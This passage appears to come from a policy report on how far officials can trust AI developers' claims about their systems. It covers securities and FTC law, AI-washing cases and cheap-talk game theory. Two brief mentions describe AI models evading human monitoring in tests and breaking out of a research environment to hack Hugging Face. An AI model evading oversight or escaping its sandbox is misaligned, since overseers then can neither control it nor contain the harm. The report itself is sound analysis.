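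The safe harbour also excludes companies that do not file regular reports with the SEC, so OpenAI has less statutory protection for its forecasts than Google does. Rule 10b-5 covers the sale of any security, listed or not, so it applies when OpenAI sells shares in a funding round. In 2018, the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company that had raised more than $700 million, with fraud.

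Investors in private companies have a harder time suing as a group. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court allowed courts to presume that shareholders had relied on a false statement, because the price on a well-developed market reflects public information. A private company's shares have no such market, so each investor has to prove reliance on the claim.

### Registration statements

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is much stricter than Rule 10b-5. If a registration statement contains an untrue statement of material fact when it takes effect, people who bought the shares it covers can sue the company without proving intent to deceive. They can also sue if it leaves out a material fact that the law required it to include, whereas Rule 10b-5 does not allow suits over such an omission alone. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are liable too, unless they can show that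 they investigated properly.

The same claim can therefore carry different risks depending on where a developer makes it. If Anthropic's 80% figure were materially wrong in a registration statement, buyers could sue even if the error was honest. If the error appeared only in the June blog post, they would have to prove scienter.

| Where the claim appears | Must investors prove scienter? | Does the safe harbour cover forecasts? |
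| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration statement for an initial public offering | No, under Section 11 | No |
| Quarterly report of a listed company | Yes | Yes, if it meets the conditions |
| Blog post or interview by a listed company | Yes | Yes, if it meets the conditions |
| Pitch to investors by a private company | Yes | No |

Under Section 11, buyers can't recover more than the price at which the company offered the shares, so Anthropic's total exposure can't exceed what its offering raised. They also can't recover anything while the shares are worth more than the offer price, so a false sentence in the S-1 could cost Anthropic nothing under Section 11 for years if the share price held up.

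### Risks that have already happened

Companies usually word their risk factors with "could" or "may", even when the harm has already begun. Matrixx, for example, warned in a quarterly report that product liability claims could hurt its business, but did not disclose that two people had already sued over their loss of smell.

The Ninth Circuit dealt with this problem in *In re Alphabet* (2021). In 2018 Google found that a bug in its social network, Google+, had let outside developers see private profile data for about three years. According to the complaint, an internal memo warned executives that disclosing the bug would attract regulators' attention. Alphabet's next two quarterly reports told investors there had been no material changes to its risk factors, which described security failures as events that might happen. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug that October. The court let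 the investors' claim go ahead because a warning that treats a risk as hypothetical can mislead if the risk has already happened. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

The Ninth Circuit went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned in its annual report for 2016 that improper access to users' data could harm its reputation and business. Investors alleged that it already knew the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained such data. Facebook argued that its business had not yet been harmed, but the court held that the warning could still mislead because it presented improper access as a mere possibility. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on it. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan and two other states, has been more forgiving, reasoning that a reasonable investor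 reads risk factors as statements about the future.

A general warning is much safer for a company. Align's quarterly report said that demand "may not increase as rapidly as we anticipate", and in *Macomb* the Ninth Circuit found that sentence not concrete enough to be false, although the pension fund had also failed to argue the point.

An AI developer would take a legal risk by stating in a filing that "our models could evade human monitoring" after its own tests had caught a model doing so. Anthropic reworded one of its risk factors before its shares went on sale. When a developer writes in a filing that something "could" happen, officials at any agency can ask the company in writing whether it already has, without going to court.

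### Investor protection as a safety tool

Materiality would be a problem for a safety regulator who relied on this law, because it measures harm to shareholders, who can lose no more than the value of their shares. In the earlier example, a 1-in-1,000 chance that the developer's system causes a disaster and destroys the company would cost shareholders an expected $118 million, a tenth of 1% of the company's value. Shareholders might reasonably ignore that risk, but the public could not if the disaster killed a million people. The calculation counts those deaths only through their effect on the share price.

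Securities litigation is also slow, because investors generally sue after the price has fallen and the courts take years. Basic issued its denials in 1977 and 1978, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988. Alphabet's settlement came about six years after Google found the bug. A regulator worried about a model that a developer might release next month can't wait that long.

Securities law punishes overstatement more readily than silence. Investors can sue over an exaggerated claim, but a developer that says nothing about a dangerous result is often not liable. It can even publish good results and withhold bad ones, since the Ninth Circuit held in *Macomb* that Align's praise of its business in China did not oblige it to disclose the negative facts. A false denial, however, can lead to a lawsuit. Basic's shareholders sued because the company had denied being in merger talks, and a developer that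 falsely denied a breakthrough would face the same kind of claim from people who sold too early.

Legal penalties still make filings more reliable than interviews. Lawyers, auditors and underwriters review a registration statement because they or their clients may have to pay for mistakes in it, while a podcast interview gets no such review. Securities law also covers informal remarks. In 2018 the SEC sued Musk for tweeting that he had secured funding to take Tesla private, and he and the company paid $20 million each to settle. But a jury later cleared him in a shareholder lawsuit over the same tweet.

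I find this reply convincing for the facts that a filing states and much less so for the ones it leaves out.

Risk factors are especially weak evidence, because companies protect themselves by listing almost everything that could go wrong. The figures and descriptions of current operations deserve more trust. If a chief executive says on stage that an AI system already outperforms the company's researchers, an official should look for the same claim in the next quarterly report. If it isn't there, the company may have a legitimate reason, such as protecting a trade secret, or nobody may have been willing to sign a report that included it.

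## How courts and agencies have judged AI claims so far

Since 2021, investors and US agencies have brought dozens of cases over what companies said about their AI. Few of the defendants are frontier developers, but the rulings show which kinds of wording have caused companies legal trouble.

### Counting the lawsuits

Most of the cases are securities class actions, in which a few investors sue on behalf of everyone who bought the shares during a certain period. *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), by the consulting firm Charles River Associates, counts 87 AI-related class actions filed between 2021 and March 2026. *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, which Shah, Riper and Nasta wrote for another consulting firm, Secretariat, counts only 51, though it covers a longer period, from 2020 through 2025.

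The gap comes from what each firm counts. CRA includes suits over demand for a company's AI products or how much money it could make from them, and 67 of its 87 cases contain such an allegation. In one, investors accused CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, of playing down its dependence on a single data-centre supplier, an allegation unrelated to what any AI system can do.

Shah and colleagues counted a suit only if investors alleged that the company had overstated its AI, hidden the AI's risks or limits, or kept quiet about a failing algorithm. They started from a Stanford list and removed at least seven cases that made no specific allegation about AI, including one against the health testing company Sema4 that CRA counted.

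The two firms agree much more closely on AI washing, which CRA found in 37 of its cases and Shah and colleagues found in 33 of theirs. These counts are a better guide to how often investors accuse companies of exaggerating their AI. Both are small compared with the roughly 200 securities class actions that investors file in federal courts each year.

People use the term "AI-washing" loosely. Jacobsen and Liu (2026), in *The rise of 'AI-washing' claims in securities class actions*, put the number of AI-washing suits at about 29 in 2024 and 2025. But Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, reported 15 AI-related suits of every kind in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025, which also adds up to 29. Jacobsen and Liu may have been counting all AI-related suits.

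All the counts jumped in 2024. CRA's total rose from 9 in 2023 to 23 in 2024 and was 21 in 2025. Companies also began talking about AI much more, so the jump doesn't prove that they began lying more.

In CRA's cases, the median company had lost 58% of its peak market value by the end of the period in dispute, though some of that loss had nothing to do with the alleged lies. Few of the suits have finished. Shah and colleagues found eight settlements by January 2026, ranging from $1.3 million to $189 million. The median was about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities class actions generally. The sample is small, and companies often settle a weak case because a trial would cost more.

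### The first nine rulings

A company that is sued normally begins by asking the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would break the law. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025), written by lawyers at Alston & Bird, reviews all nine such rulings in AI-related class actions filed between January 2023 and June 2025. Judges granted the company's request in whole or in part in all nine.

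At least two of the nine suits, against GigaCloud and General Motors, were dismissed only in part, and important claims went forward. The lawyers concluded only that AI suits were no more likely to survive than other securities suits.

### Tesla's self-driving forecasts

Of these cases, *Lamontagne v. Tesla* comes closest to a dispute about future AI capabilities. Investors sued over statements Tesla and Elon Musk made between 2019 and 2023 about how safe the company's self-driving technology was, what it could do, and when it would drive without human help.

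In September 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed the investors' suit over Tesla's self-driving claims. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reported that she found most of the statements to be protected forecasts, too general to sue over, or not false when Musk made them. Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense* quotes parts of the order. Musk had called the cars "absurdly safe" and the driver-assistance system "superhuman". The investors argued that "superhuman" must mean safer than a human, but the order treats both phrases as corporate optimism that nobody can objectively verify. Electrek attributes this reasoning to Tesla's lawyers, although it reads as the judge's own.

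According to Jacobsen and Liu, the judge did not accept that Musk's more specific remarks, which referred to "objective numbers" on safety, were puffery. The investors still lost because they also needed facts from the time showing that what he said was untrue. One of their witnesses said that Tesla's Autopilot department "absolutely" knew the claims were exaggerated, but the judge found this too vague.

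The investors appealed and lost again in December 2025, in the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). Musk had said the technology was "capable of zero intervention drives". The judges did not read this as a claim that the cars could already drive themselves, because Musk had also said he still had to intervene.

The judges treated at least four of the eight statements about timing as opinions. The investors therefore had to show that Musk didn't honestly believe full autonomy was possible on his schedule, and they couldn't. Letters from California's vehicle regulator didn't help them, because Tesla had never told the regulator that the schedule was impossible and had confirmed that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement".

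The investors also pointed out that Musk had sold a large part of his available shares. The judges answered that he sold after the bad news was out and may have needed cash to buy Twitter. They added that Tesla had repeatedly warned investors that the technology was complex and might take longer than planned.

Courts will probably treat frontier developers' forecasts the same way. Anthropic's June prediction about longer tasks also extended a trend, so an investor would have to show that the company did not believe it. The Tesla ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, but lawyers will cite it anyway. The appeal judges refused to rehear the case, Mealey's reported in January 2026 (*9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*). By April, Tesla was asking a court to dismiss a newer suit that it said contained "nearly identical allegations"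 (Ruscoe, 2026, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*).

### GigaCloud and General Motors

GigaCloud, which runs an online marketplace for large goods such as furniture, told investors that it used "complex AI software" to run its logistics. In January 2025, a federal judge in New York let investors' lawsuit over that statement proceed. According to the complaint, the company relied instead on manual calculations and about 100 IT staff.

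The GigaCloud investors had nine former employees who had worked directly on the logistics systems, while the witness in the Tesla case could say only that a department knew. The judge dismissed the GigaCloud claims based on the company's general boasts about its marketplace technology, which he treated as "vague corporate-speak", but let the claim over its one checkable AI statement proceed past the motion to dismiss. The investors still had to prove that statement false.

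General Motors owned Cruise, a robotaxi company. In October 2023 one of Cruise's cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her along the street, and investors then sued over what the two companies had said about the cars. In March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan had to assess several of their descriptions of the cars.

| Words challenged | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Safer than a human driver" | Dismissed | The complaint described erratic driving by the cars but did not compare it with human driving |
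| "Fully driverless" | Dismissed | The companies had explained that this meant no safety driver in the car, and had disclosed that remote staff could help |
| "The human out of the loop" | Survived | A reasonable investor could take it to mean no human input at all |
| "Level 4 autonomy" | Survived | The judge could not tell at that stage whether the cars met the engineering standard behind the term |

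Pao and colleagues concluded that technical terms are riskier for companies than plain English, because judges without the expertise to assess them are reluctant to dismiss claims about them. This fits "Level 4" but not "the human out of the loop", which is plain English, yet the claim about it also survived dismissal. A simpler explanation for much of the table is that Cruise had told investors what it meant by "fully driverless". A frontier developer could protect itself the same way by defining AGI in the document where it claims to have built it.

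Companies also do well in court when they phrase claims as beliefs. In August 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed an investors' suit against GitLab, which sells software development tools, over its AI features. According to Pao and colleagues, the judge relied partly on the company's habit of writing "we believe" and "we think". The investors had three former employees as witnesses, but none named a feature that had fallen short.

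### A false claim to a private investor

In April 2026 an investor in a tiny private company won outright in the Delaware Court of Chancery (*Kevin Kulak v. Itshak (“Itzik”) On, et al*, 2026). Siblings Itzik and Keren-Or On had founded the company, Movado, to make a phone app for people with muscle and joint problems. In June 2020 they prepared an investor presentation that described a "fully autonomous exercise coach" and stated that the app "is visually monitoring the user" to check posture and count repetitions. Kevin Kulak lent the company $250,000 that autumn and never got it back.

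Movado had no working product when the siblings made the presentation. Keren-Or On admitted this under questioning and called the autonomous platform a "vision". Her brother said he was "not a technical person". Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, the court's chief judge, answered that a reasonable person would find out whether the technology worked before asking investors for millions of dollars.

The siblings argued that their statements were forward-looking. McCormick disagreed because they had described the app in the present tense without saying it was still in development. She found them liable for fraud without a trial but left a separate claim about their duties to shareholders undecided.

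In May, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) called the decision a "stark warning" and a sign that Delaware courts will not always excuse AI washing as puffery. That would matter because many US companies are incorporated there. But the decision never uses the word "puffery", and the siblings' main defence was about forecasts. Their lawyers had withdrawn two years earlier, and one sibling had admitted the central fact. A well-funded developer would mount a much stronger defence.

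The decision is still useful for judging private developers' pitches because Kulak sued under Delaware's ordinary fraud law, which does not require publicly traded stock or a class of shareholders. He had to show that the siblings knowingly or recklessly made a false statement to get him to invest, that he justifiably relied on it, and that he lost money.

### The SEC and federal prosecutors

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. *The First Real Test*, a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes both cases. Delphia said it used AI to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found that neither firm had the capabilities it advertised.

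Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000 to settle with the SEC, without admitting or denying its findings. The SEC brought the cases under the Investment Advisers Act, which imposes stricter duties on advisers than most companies face. Because both firms settled, no judge ruled on how far the SEC's legal theory extends.

Executives can also face criminal prosecution. Kubient, an advertising technology company, told investors in its share offering that its AI tool had prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than rival products. According to the SEC, the company had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. According to CRA, the Justice Department in April 2026 indicted the chief executive and finance chief of iLearningEngines, an AI company that had already gone bankrupt, for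 allegedly defrauding investors and banks.

Albert Saniger's case could be the first to reach a trial. He founded Nate, a shopping app, and raised more than $40 million by telling investors that its AI completed purchases "without human intervention". He claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%. In April 2025 the SEC sued him and federal prosecutors in New York indicted him, alleging that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors in a Philippine call center typed in the orders. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate, and had staff put investors' orders first so that the app would look seamless.

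The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* dates the alleged deception from spring 2019 to December 2022. Saniger pleaded not guilty, and MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims* (2025) reported that he could live in Spain on a $250,000 bond. By mid-2026 neither court had ruled on whether the charges were sound. In the criminal case, the two sides had until September to file pretrial motions, and the judge had set a conference for November 5. The SEC's case was moving more slowly because the agency had to deliver the papers to Saniger in Spain.

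In charging Saniger, the government alleges that people were doing the work. Payroll records and evidence of a call center can establish that, so the charges did not require a theory of machine intelligence.

The SEC has said it will keep looking for AI washing, and it has a unit for cyber and emerging technologies whose work includes AI fraud. But SEC enforcement actions of all kinds fell from 146 in the first half of 2025 to 122 in the first half of 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), although the pace picked up in the second quarter.

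### The FTC's rule on evidence

Under the FTC's substantiation rule, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about a product before making the claim. An objective claim is one that somebody could test. The FTC set out this principle in 1972, in a case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment, and explained it in a 1984 policy statement.

How much evidence is reasonable depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting proof, and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement claims a particular level of proof, for example by saying "independent tests show", the company must have at least that much.

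The FTC therefore has less to prove than an investor who sues. It can win without proving that anyone meant to deceive or that the claim was false, if it shows that the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. Suppose a developer advertises that its coding agent does a day of an engineer's work in an hour, but runs no proper test until the FTC writes to it. A good result would come too late to substantiate the claim, although the FTC might then decide that the case was not worth pursuing.

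In April 2025 the FTC applied the rule to Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the company had trained the tool to judge academic writing, and independent testing found it was only 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance. The settlement, which the FTC made final that August, imposed no fine but required Workado to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence, keep the evidence for any future claim, and write to its customers about the settlement.

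Since then the FTC has become more lenient towards AI companies in one respect. In December 2025, following a review that the White House had called for in its AI Action Plan that July, it cancelled a year-old order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. It decided that its original complaint had no sound legal basis and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. But the Rytr case was about what customers might do with the tool, and the FTC had never accused the company of exaggerating the tool's abilities. The FTC still enforced the rule against unsupported claims after the White House plan came out, finalising the Workado order a month later.

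The rule protects people who buy products, so it works less well for claims about transformative capabilities. It fits an advertisement for a coding agent better than an essay about the future of research. An executive who says AI will cure most diseases within ten years isn't describing anything a customer can buy today.

### Forecasts of transformative AI

Neither investors nor any US agency appears to have brought a case over a forecast of transformative AI. CRA sorted the 87 lawsuits it reviewed into eight categories of allegation, none of which is for such forecasts. Many of the suits involve predictions, but mostly about sales, costs or customers over the next few quarters. In the enforcement cases and the rulings that went against companies, the disputed statements nearly always described what a product could do at the time.

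Forecasts of transformative AI are hard to sue over. Investors sue when a price falls and they can name the statement that misled them, which has not yet happened with predictions for 2030. Demis Hassabis's forecast of human-level AI is similar to Elon Musk's timetables for self-driving cars, but vaguer.

Musk's praise of Grok 4 is about what it can do now, but a judge who found "superhuman" too vague would probably find "PhD level" too vague as well.

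The existing cases are also a poor model for frontier developers, whose AI plainly exists. Prosecutors can ask whether software or a call center placed Nate's orders, but nobody doubts that Claude writes code. Weiner (2026), a lawyer who defends companies in securities suits, argued in the commentary *Inflated AI claims are under fire* that many disputes have already shifted from whether the AI is real to whether it changes the economics of the business. His example was Innodata, a data company that clearly works in AI but has had to defend how large a part AI plays in its business. For Anthropic, the matching question is whether the code Claude writes speeds up research, and no court has had to answer a question like that.

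Hardly any of the suits accuse a company of understating AI. Investors in Reddit allege that it played down how much traffic it was losing to Google's AI-generated search answers, and investors in CVS allege that it hid its use of AI to deny insurance claims. Neither company is accused of concealing how powerful its own models are. If a frontier developer did that, officials would have no precedent to follow. Cases under California's frontier AI law, which bans some false statements about catastrophic risk, may eventually supply one.

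## How far to trust a claim that costs nothing to make

Most claims about transformative capabilities never reach a court, but officials still have to decide how much to believe them. Many are what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make and that the listener can't check directly. Examples include Hassabis's forecast of human-level AI and Anthropic's undated remark about how soon recursive self-improvement could come. *Communication games between managers and market* (Jiang, 2025) argues that earnings forecasts come close, because the safe harbour for forward-looking statements lowers the cost of lying.

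An official who knows how a speaker is biased can often learn something from cheap talk, even when the speaker has shares to sell, and economists have worked out how much.

### What a biased speaker can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver takes an action that affects them both. Here the sender is a developer that has tested a new system, and the receiver is an official.

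Let m be the true power of the system, from 0 for an ordinary product to 1 for a fully transformative one. The developer knows m, while the official knows only that every value is equally likely. The developer makes a statement, and the official then chooses the strength of the response, y, on the same scale. The official wants y to equal m, but the developer wants it to equal m + b, where b is the gap between their interests. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between y and the response it wanted.

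Suppose b = 0.1. If the official believed exact numbers, a developer whose system was at 0.3 would report 0.4 and get the response it wanted. The official would soon learn to subtract 0.1. The developer would then report 0.5, the official would subtract 0.2, and before long the official could learn nothing from the numbers.

Vaguer language works better because it rules out small exaggerations. Say that the developer can only use the words "low" and "high", and says "high" whenever m is above some boundary a. After "low", the official's best response is the middle of the range from 0 to a. After "high", it is the middle of the range from a to 1. A developer exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the two words, or it would switch. It wants a response of a + 0.1, so that figure has to lie halfway between the official's two responses:

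a + 0.1 = ½ × [a/2 + (a + 1)/2]

This gives a = 0.3, so the official responds at 0.15 to "low" and at 0.65 to "high". A developer at 0.2 wants a response of 0.3. Saying "high" would get a response 0.35 above that, and saying "low" would get one 0.15 below it, so the developer truthfully says "low".

The developer can't use a third word. Jiang works through the general case, in which each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it. When b = 0.1, that difference is 0.4, so ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 fill the scale, which has length 1, while three ranges would take up more than 1.2. When b = 0.02, the developer can use up to five words. Once b reaches 0.25, the developer can't use even a second word, and the official learns nothing.

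Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender in their model always reveals only which range the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in part of the original proof, and the theorem still holds.

With b = 0.1, two crude words cut the official's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031, or by nearly two-thirds. The developer's expected loss falls by the same amount, so it also gains from being believed, and it would do even better if its bias were smaller.

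An official should therefore read a biased developer's statement as a range. In the example, "high" covers 0.3 to 1 and "low" covers 0 to 0.3, so a company that likes to impress people is more informative when it makes a modest claim. Anthropic has reasons to talk up its progress, so when its system card put its overall acceleration "well short of" a doubling, officials learned more than they would have from another prediction of rapid change.

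If an executive wants an official to be as impressed as possible whatever the truth is, a plain boast is uninformative, because the executive would make it regardless. In *Cheap Talk*, an MIT lecture, Wolitzky (2024) describes a partial way around this. A seller has two goods, and the buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which good the buyer picks, so the buyer can believe the seller about which one is better. In Wolitzky's example, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

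In the same way, an official could believe a developer that says its model is better at finding software flaws than at designing proteins, even if the developer only wants to impress. This reasoning fails if one of those skills brings tighter rules or more customers than the other. Wolitzky also doubts that the result is robust, since a seller with even a slight preference between the goods might base its claims on that preference.

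Wolitzky adds that every game of this kind has an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own) where the sender's words are meaningless and the receiver ignores them. Officials who dismiss every announcement can help bring this about, because a developer that expects no official to listen has no reason to choose its words with officials in mind.

### What developers want officials to believe

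To use the model, an official needs some idea of b for the company, including whether it is positive or negative. Developers have several motives, which don't all push b in the same direction.

Developers usually have a financial incentive to exaggerate. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about 20 times its annualized revenue of $47 billion (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). That price makes sense only if investors expect much more growth. Annualized revenue did grow, to $65 billion by August, but a company valued this highly still loses a lot if people stop believing in its future.

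Recruiting also gives developers a reason to predict breakthroughs, because many researchers want to work wherever they expect the next one. Warnings can help with recruiting too, since researchers who worry about AI may prefer an employer that shares their concern. Competition for researchers is fierce. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a claim that Meta's technology chief disputed.

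Fear of liability, by contrast, gives companies a reason to understate danger. Future plaintiffs can quote a company's written statement that its model is dangerous, so its lawyers will prefer silence or mild language. An admission made despite this deserves extra weight. In August 2026, as Kahn reported, OpenAI said that an unreleased model called Astra posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's safety framework. But it said so while explaining how it had tightened security after other OpenAI models broke out of a research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, so it was already under pressure to be frank.

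Developers also want to shape the rules governments write. People disagree most about the direction of this motive, because a company may want fewer rules for itself or more for its rivals.

### The charge that warnings are marketing or capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that the creatures are real. He wrote that he was "deeply afraid", and that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI was only a tool (Clark, 2025).

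The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", answered him on X. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when a company bends regulation to serve itself, often at its competitors' expense. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

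The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* made a similar case about Amodei, arguing that heavier regulation would probably entrench his company and undermine its competitors. The dispute resumed in August 2026 on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. According to Kahn, the investor Gavin Baker complained there that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI, which had fed opposition to new data centres. Sacks repeated the charge of capture and said that a regulatory agency, a "DMV for AI", would leave models waiting for approval while China raced ahead.

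Clark found Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

The most detailed reply is *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Anthropic had supported California's frontier AI law, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, so the law applied to it and to almost no startups. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, and that the company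 had given up revenue by refusing to sell to companies controlled by China. In August 2026 he said that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller ones an advantage.

Amodei has the stronger argument on the California law, since a company trying to crush startups would not ask for them to be exempt. Sacks's point is stronger against a system of licences or compulsory testing before release, because a trillion-dollar company can afford to wait for approval. Kahn, who sides with Amodei overall, concedes that big restaurant chains probably comply with food regulations more easily than small restaurants do, though San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Rules for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also need a careful look because Anthropic competes with those models. Amodei favours rules that leave room for them while addressing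 their particular risks.

Baker's complaint counts against the idea that warnings are advertising. If Amodei's warnings are making the public hostile and data centres harder to build, they are poor advertising, at least outside the market for business software. Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic played down the danger in its S-1 also counts against the idea, since a company would stress the danger in a prospectus if doing so helped sell shares.

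Clark gave his critics some support when he told his audience that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which sounds like a political strategy. But he also urged the public to "Force us to share economic data" and to press AI companies for similar evidence about mental health and misaligned systems. A company that was bluffing would be taking a risk by inviting this.

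Sacks and Baker have interests too, since people who invest in AI startups tend to gain from lighter rules. Their statements about Anthropic's motives are as easy to make as Anthropic's statements about AI, and an official should discount both. Proof of a motive would not settle whether the warnings are true, because a company can profit from a real danger. A motive only makes it more likely that the company would have issued the same warning if there were no danger.

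### Speaking to investors and regulators at once

Anthropic's June post reached investors and governments on the same day. Farrell and Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a second audience can make a speaker either more or less honest.

In their model there are two possible states, which here are that the developer has a new capability or that it doesn't. For each of the two audiences in each state, the official writes down what the developer gains if that audience believes the truth instead of the opposite. A negative number means that the developer would rather lie to that audience in that state. The developer can speak credibly to one audience in private if neither of that audience's numbers is negative. In public it can't tell the two audiences different things, so the official adds their numbers together for each state, and the developer can speak credibly only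 if neither total is negative.

The numbers in this table are invented. In each pair, the first figure applies if the capability is real and the second if it isn't.

| Situation | Investors | Regulators | Total in public | Where the developer is credible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulators would impose costly rules | +3, −1 | −2, +2 | +1, +1 | Only in public |
| Regulators would respond sensibly, but investors are easy to fool | +3, −2 | +1, +1 | +4, −1 | Only in private with regulators |
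| The developer wants rules that hurt its rivals | +3, −1 | +2, −1 | +5, −2 | Nowhere |

In the first situation, the developer would privately exaggerate to investors and play things down to regulators. In public, each temptation checks the other. A developer without the capability would gain 1 from investors by claiming to have it, since they would soon find out, but lose 2 from pointless rules. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that wants its bond-raters to think it rich and its union to think it poor.

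They call the second situation subversion. The developer would be honest with regulators in private, but it exaggerates in public because investors are also listening. An official would therefore learn more from a private meeting than from the company's blog.

The third situation is roughly what Sacks alleges. If Anthropic wants heavy regulation because rivals would suffer more from it, then it has reason to sound powerful to both investors and regulators, and its public warnings are uninformative. If regulation mainly hurts Anthropic, its public claims deserve more trust than its private ones. So the official needs to know who would bear the burden of the rules a developer asks for, and can often find out from the text of the bill.

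Policy can change how much a developer risks by boasting. One that boasted to investors in 2023 risked very little from US regulators. By the time of the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026, a reputation for dangerous products could cost a company sales. This should have made public boasts a little more honest, although nobody has measured the effect.

Sometimes a speaker would rather neither audience learn the truth. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that if a public statement would force such a speaker to be honest, the speaker may refuse to make one while still offering meaningless assurances in private. An official who gets a confidential briefing on something the company won't say publicly should ask why. Trade secrets and national security are good reasons. Rivals are also listening, and Jiang describes work on managers who publish ranges instead of exact forecasts because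 they want investors to hear good news and competitors to hear bad news.

The theory has some experimental support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play such games in a laboratory. Senders conveyed more information in games where theory allowed honest communication than in games where it allowed only empty talk, and adding a second audience changed what they told the first. However, the players had far less at stake than a chief executive with billions of dollars at risk.

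### Reputation and when it runs out

Developers deal with the same officials repeatedly, so a lie now can make officials less likely to believe them later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who doesn't know whether the speaker is a friend. The speaker becomes credible by providing accurate and valuable information over time. Even a speaker with bad motives benefits from doing this, until one large lie would gain them more than keeping their reputation.

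A rough calculation with invented figures shows when reputation might stop keeping a developer honest. Suppose that being believed is worth $2 billion a year to a developer, and that it discounts future money at 10% a year. Its reputation is then worth about $2 billion / 0.1 = $20 billion, which would be foolish to risk to make a product launch sound better. But if one false claim could add 5% to the value of a $1 trillion company, the gain would be $50 billion, and the threat to its reputation would no longer be enough to deter the claim.

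A good record is therefore least reassuring when the stakes are highest, for instance just before a share offering. It is also less reassuring when a developer thinks it is two years from a decisive lead over everyone else, because it then has less reason to care what officials will think of it in ten years.

Reputation also protects the public less when honest mistakes are common. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) studied a speaker whose honesty and ability are both unknown. The speaker reports how confident it is and earns a fee if the listener relies on it. They found that completely honest reporting could not be sustained, because listeners who assumed the speaker was honest would blame any failure on bad luck, and the speaker could then exaggerate safely. An executive whose forecast fails can likewise blame the unpredictability of research, often correctly.

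Another warning for officials in Arghal and colleagues' paper is that modesty isn't always honest. The listener finds out how good the speaker is only by relying on it, so a speaker that expects to fail can protect its reputation by sounding unsure and discouraging the listener from doing so.

### Updating on an announcement

Suppose a developer announces that its system can do most AI research by itself, and an official had put the chance of this at 10% before the announcement. Suppose also that a developer with such a system would announce it 90% of the time, and that a developer without one would make the same announcement 60% of the time, whether from optimism or salesmanship. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of about 14% that the claim is true.

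Out of 1,000 developers in this position, 100 have the system and 90 of them announce it. Of the other 900, 540 make the announcement anyway. So the claim is true for 90 of the 630 developers that make it:

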